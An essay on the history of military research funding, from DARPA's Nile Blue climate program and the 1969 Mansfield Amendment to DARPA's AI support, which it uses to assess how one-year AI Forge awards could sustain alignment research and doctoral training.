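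RAND (1977) dates its part of the work from 1969 to 1975, and Weinberger says DARPA finished in 1976. DARPA stopped because it funds research for fixed terms, although many climate questions remained. NSF and NOAA, the federal ocean and atmosphere agency, took over the work, and Perry continued it at NSF. Nile Blue lasted about seven years, longer than most DARPA programs do now. It also created a new research community. Warren Wiscombe, an applied mathematician who became a climate scientist through the program, recalled "brick walls" between the sciences it brought together.

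### What the Mansfield Amendment required

Nile Blue began just as Congress was trying to stop the military from funding general science. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which became known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Pentagon from spending that year's research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) said the provision could end most Pentagon grants at Harvard but probably wouldn't.

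The law did not define a "direct and apparent relationship," and the Pentagon gave its reviewers no criteria. The results varied accordingly, as congressional auditors found in GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*:

- The Navy rejected 219 of its 2,493 basic research projects. In general physics, the first reviewers rejected five of 200 projects, but their superiors raised the total to 47.
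- The Air Force rejected 151 of 1,896. Reviewers had rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them because they might help with communications and surveillance.
- ARPA rejected none, so its new climate research presumably passed. Its director said the agency had already reoriented its projects toward defense in 1967 and 1968.

The Navy also had a category for projects that failed the test as written but could pass if someone reworded the title or objectives. Some research therefore survived because of how its managers described it.

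The armed services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. The rejected projects that had fiscal 1970 funding accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2% of that year's research funds. The long-term loss was larger, because the services paid for projects in installments and would probably have continued many of them for years.

Some officials went further than the law required. An Air Force assistant secretary told Physics Today (*Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, 1970) that his research budget was falling by far more than the value of the doubtful projects. The Air Force had therefore used section 203 mainly to choose what to cut. It also considered stopping projects funded with money from earlier years, which the law did not cover.

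The effect on universities was uneven. Air Force officials decided to phase out nuclear physics, but Science and Revolution's *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, a study of Stanford, found no significant change in the kind of work the Pentagon funded there. Most of Stanford's contracts already met the test. Physics Today reported in early 1970 that some researchers worried about telling the Pentagon their work was militarily relevant, because they might then have to explain themselves to student protesters who had heard them call it "pure."

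The rule today is much looser. Under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary or the secretary of the relevant service need only judge the research to be of "potential interest" to the Pentagon. Research on why a military AI system might pursue the wrong goal easily meets that standard. A shrinking budget is a greater danger to alignment funding, because officials who have to cut something can apply a stricter test than the law requires.

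The Pentagon's basic research budget fell by about a tenth between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the 2027 request would cut it by another tenth. If Congress approves the request for DARPA, that agency's total budget would rise by 17% in 2027. Three years are too few to establish a trend, but these changes favor DARPA, which mostly funds applied work for fixed terms.

### AI's decades with DARPA

DARPA's record with AI is more encouraging. The agency provided most U.S. support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). For the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers could work essentially without regard to immediate applications.

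Staff rotated then too, but with more continuity. The head of ARPA's computing office could choose his own successor, so one vision of computing lasted through several changes of leadership in the 1960s. The National Research Council notes that multiyear contracts also let doctoral students count on support until they finished. ARPA gave graduates who moved to other universities little help in continuing the same research, although they spread its methods.

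Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" after 1969, but ARPA demanded more interim reports and tangible results. It did so partly because of the Mansfield Amendment and partly because it had created a formal AI program with its own budget line, which made the spending easier to question. In 1973, a skeptical British report prompted the Pentagon to review its own AI research, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a clearer mission.

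The field kept growing anyway. Membership in the AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and the elite laboratories may well have suffered. But by then AI had spread to many universities that had never had a large DARPA contract.

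DARPA's spending on AI later rose sharply as its purpose changed. In 1983 the agency announced a ten-year, $1 billion program that included a self-driving vehicle for the Army. Total federal funding for AI research grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share rose from 58% to 69%. Over the same period, civilian agencies raised their support for basic AI research from $12 million to $35 million.

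DARPA might likewise support alignment research for thirty years, yet move from studying why networks learn the wrong goals to buying tools that help the Army field its trucks. Individual directors can speed up such a shift. According to the Good Science Project, Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, made many funding decisions depend on whether one of the armed services had budgeted money to continue the project. Under that rule, a study of learned goals would need a military customer before anyone knew whether it worked.

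### A five-year doctorate on one-year awards

DARPA's usual programs last about four years, which nearly covers a doctorate, but AI Forge's awards last 12 months. Teams can spend the money on students' stipends and tuition, but GovSignals describes no way to renew a finished project. A university can submit a revised idea in a later cycle only if the idea fits that cycle's challenges. DARPA plans to revisit the challenges every six months, so they could change about ten times during a student's degree.

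Suppose a student starts on a new award and needs four more to finish. Let $r$ be the chance of winning the next award each time. DARPA has published no such figure, so the values below are assumptions. If the student's funding ends with the first failure, then

$$P(\text{five funded years}) = r^4$$

$$\text{expected funded years} = 1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + r^4$$

| Assumed chance of each new award | Chance of five funded years | Expected funded years |
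|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 41% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 66% | 4.1 |

An 80% success rate would be generous for a competition that allows each university only one abstract per cycle. Even at that rate, the student would be more likely than not to lose funding before finishing. The rate would have to be about 95% to give the student an 80% chance of five funded years. A four-year grant with an 80% renewal rate would give the same chance, because the student would need only one renewal.

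A doctoral student can continue after an award ends if the professor has another grant or the student teaches for a year. But then the stability comes from another funder or the university. A professor might therefore use AI Forge money for computing and experienced postdocs, and put students on longer grants. This would support a series of experiments but do less to train new alignment researchers. DARPA and NSF say they want AI Forge to build a "durable research ecosystem," which will be hard to do with one-year awards alone.

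### What outlasted the Explainable AI program

XAI ended in 2021, and DARPA did not make interpretability a main goal again until it launched AI Forge in 2026. A student who began a doctorate as XAI was ending could have finished before AI Forge made its first awards. The best-documented XAI research to continue after the program is the MIT group's work on the insides of neural networks, which others were still extending in 2024. That work could continue without new DARPA funding because the group had other funders and had published its methods. The group may not be typical of XAI's twelve teams, since a group that attracts several funders is more likely than most to survive the loss of one.

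Software can stay in use after funding ends for the people who wrote it. The Pentagon's AI office could keep using GARD's defenses without employing anyone to study why they fail. Research on doctored media did continue, because Turek designed a successor program.

### Steadier forms of support

The armed services' research offices have funded some work for much longer than DARPA usually does. When the Mansfield Amendment forced a review, GAO found that the Army had supported one project in mathematical theory for 15 years, for a total of $343,000, and that the Navy had spent $256,000 over 14 years on preventing tooth decay. Each cost less than $25,000 a year, not adjusted for inflation. Grants on that scale would suit a theorist working on how networks learn goals, but not a team running experiments on the largest models.

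Both projects failed the review, so even long-running support from a service office was not permanent. Such support could still complement DARPA's. In the 1960s, the Office of Naval Research often gave researchers small contracts, and ARPA then funded the promising projects on a larger scale. An alignment researcher could use a service grant to keep a small group together between DARPA programs.

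A university laboratory with broad military funding can take more chances. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project through an informal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory, without a call for proposals. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for helping to supervise graduate students. The Pentagon still has university-affiliated research centers, but AI Forge excludes them.

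Civilian agencies can take over research funding when the military withdraws it, if they have the money and the interest. After the 1969 law, NSF's budget request for 1971 included extra money for good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped. Several of the Pentagon's basic research programs in computer science also moved to NSF.

### One patron or several hosts

Weinberger gives DARPA much of the credit for the scientific consensus on climate change and calls Nile Blue the start of American government research on the subject. Her account relies heavily on interviews conducted decades later with officials who ran the program and scientists it had paid. The dates don't support her claim that Nile Blue came first. Smagorinsky's laboratory had been building climate models within the Weather Bureau since 1955, and NSF NCAR, a national center for atmospheric research, opened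 in Colorado in 1960 with NSF money. Rapp, speaking for the RAND program in 1970, called the work of Smagorinsky's laboratory "an outstanding example" of how faithfully models could represent the atmosphere.

Military money still mattered at times. The armed services helped pay for the first computer forecasts, and ARPA (later DARPA) rescued RAND's climate simulations when NSF was about to cancel them. A few years later, NSF helped take over the work DARPA was dropping. So the civilian funder was not always the steadier one, and climate modelers benefited because the two agencies did not lose interest at the same time.

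The agencies also had different reasons for paying. Hopes and fears about controlling the weather brought large sums into climate research, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, but governments and scientists had mostly abandoned the grand schemes by the mid-1970s. Climate research would have been in trouble if it had depended entirely on those schemes, but farmers, airlines and shipping companies still needed forecasts, which gave the weather agency a reason to keep studying the atmosphere.

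The doctoral example shows how much a second host can help. Suppose the student's laboratory applies to two funders every year, either grant is enough, and each funder says yes 80% of the time. The chance that at least one pays in a given year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.96$$

and the chance that this happens in all four remaining years is $0.96^4$, or about 85%, compared with 41% for one funder. This assumes that the funders decide independently and that the laboratory can return to one that has turned it down. DARPA and NSF are not fully independent, because Congress funds both and could cut both in the same year. A philanthropy or Britain's Alignment Project would add more protection than another Pentagon office.

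Climate science probably lasted because it gained several hosts, although we can't know how it would have fared without the military ones. Alignment research already has some of the same conditions in place, including a civilian partner in the AI Forge program. NSF could take over the program's best projects, as it did with part of Nile Blue, but it would need to set aside money for them before DARPA's funding ended.
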